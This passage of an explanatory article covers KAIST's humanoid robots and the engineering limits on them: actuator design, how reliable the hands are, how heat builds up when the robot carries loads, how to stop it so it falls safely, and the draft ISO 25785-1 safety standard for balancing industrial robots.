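Park's laboratory already works this way, having carried its motor models and learning methods from HOUND to the hopper and then to the two-legged machines. But Hwangbo's group attributes RAIBO2's range to designing the mechanics, electronics and control together, because improving one part alone was not enough. An actuator that suits many robots may therefore not be the best one for any of them, and each robot still needs its own engineering to finish it.

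One argument for building robots in Korea is that it would reduce dependence on China. In 설 (2026), *"사람처럼 뛰고 돈다"…대학 연구팀이 만든 ‘K-휴머노이드’ 현장*, Park Il-woo, who directs robotics programmes at a state agency for industrial research, says that many university laboratories have a Unitree G1 and often no Korean parts. This is one official's impression, not a count, but his agency helps to fund Hae-Won Park's work.

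He was speaking at an event held by Robotis, a Korean company that had given its own humanoid to teams from four universities for free. After about a month of training, the students' robots performed taekwondo kicks, handstands and running jumps. The result shows how quickly acrobatics have become ordinary. By August 2026, building a humanoid that could kick and jump no longer set a laboratory apart, though custom-built actuators and a useful payload still might.

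### Hands and endurance

To do factory work, the robot first needs hands that last. A hand close to a human one has 17 to 23 independent joint movements, according to Hwang Jung-hoon, who leads robotics research at the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. In an October talk, he called reliability the hardest part, because hands are constantly in contact with objects and break easily. If each of 20 joints has a 99% chance of lasting a month, the whole hand has an 82% chance, and a pair of hands has a 67% chance. KAIST has published nothing about how well its humanoid's hands work or how long they last.

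KAIST has not published a battery life for the humanoid either, and carrying a load shortens it. A 72.5-kilogram robot carrying 25 kilograms weighs 34% more, so in the same posture its legs need roughly 34% more torque and current. Heat in the motor windings depends on the square of the current, so it rises by about 80%.

Low gear ratios make this worse, so a robot that slowly lifts boxes all day might do better with higher ratios. The group's choice of low ratios makes sense if the robot has to walk quickly, recover from shoves and carry loads in the same shift. A test that logged temperatures over several hours of carrying, as Hwangbo's group did for running, would show whether the motors can handle that work.

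### Falling safely

Cutting the power to a conventional robot arm makes it safe because brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid without power falls over. When a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall topples, its top hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, and it could strike anyone within 1.8 metres. A 72.5-kilogram robot would do serious harm, even without a box in its hands.

An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to keep the motors running long enough for the robot to crouch or sit down. If the fault has disabled the motors, the battery or the computer, the remaining option is to keep people out of reach. Joints with low gear ratios yield when a person bumps into an arm, but they don't protect anyone from the weight of a falling robot.

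Research on such problems is growing unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which concern physical safety, including collision avoidance and control that copes with faults and falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards, and researchers have been slow to adopt the main safety standards.

Dance videos and push tests cannot fill this gap. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot will handle the rare, confusing situations that decide whether it is safe. The main example is a home with children, pets and clutter. A factory is more orderly, but it has forklifts, oily floors and tired people.

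### The unfinished safety standard

Engineers are writing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots of this kind. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* recorded it as a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so experts were still commenting on the text. National standards bodies have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish it.

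Novanta, a supplier of robot parts, takes part in the working group. Its *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025. On that schedule, the standard would appear around July 2028. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard.

Companies may put humanoids to work without safety fences before the standard is due. Koetsier expected this to start within 18 months of October 2026. Hyundai plans to bring more than 20,000 Atlas robots into its factory in the US state of Georgia from 2028.

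Once finished, ISO 25785-1 will only partly cover a robot like KAIST's. It applies to workplaces that keep the public out, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. The draft also leaves out the hazards of moving on vertical surfaces, which may exclude the ladder that Park's group wants its robot to climb. A second part, on fitting such robots into a particular job, has yet to be written.

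The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it would not apply to Park's humanoid if someone still has to steer it with a joystick.

Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported in September that a separate international performance standard will test walking robots for speed and on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Results from such a test would let factory owners compare KAIST's humanoid with its competitors, which the group's own videos do not.
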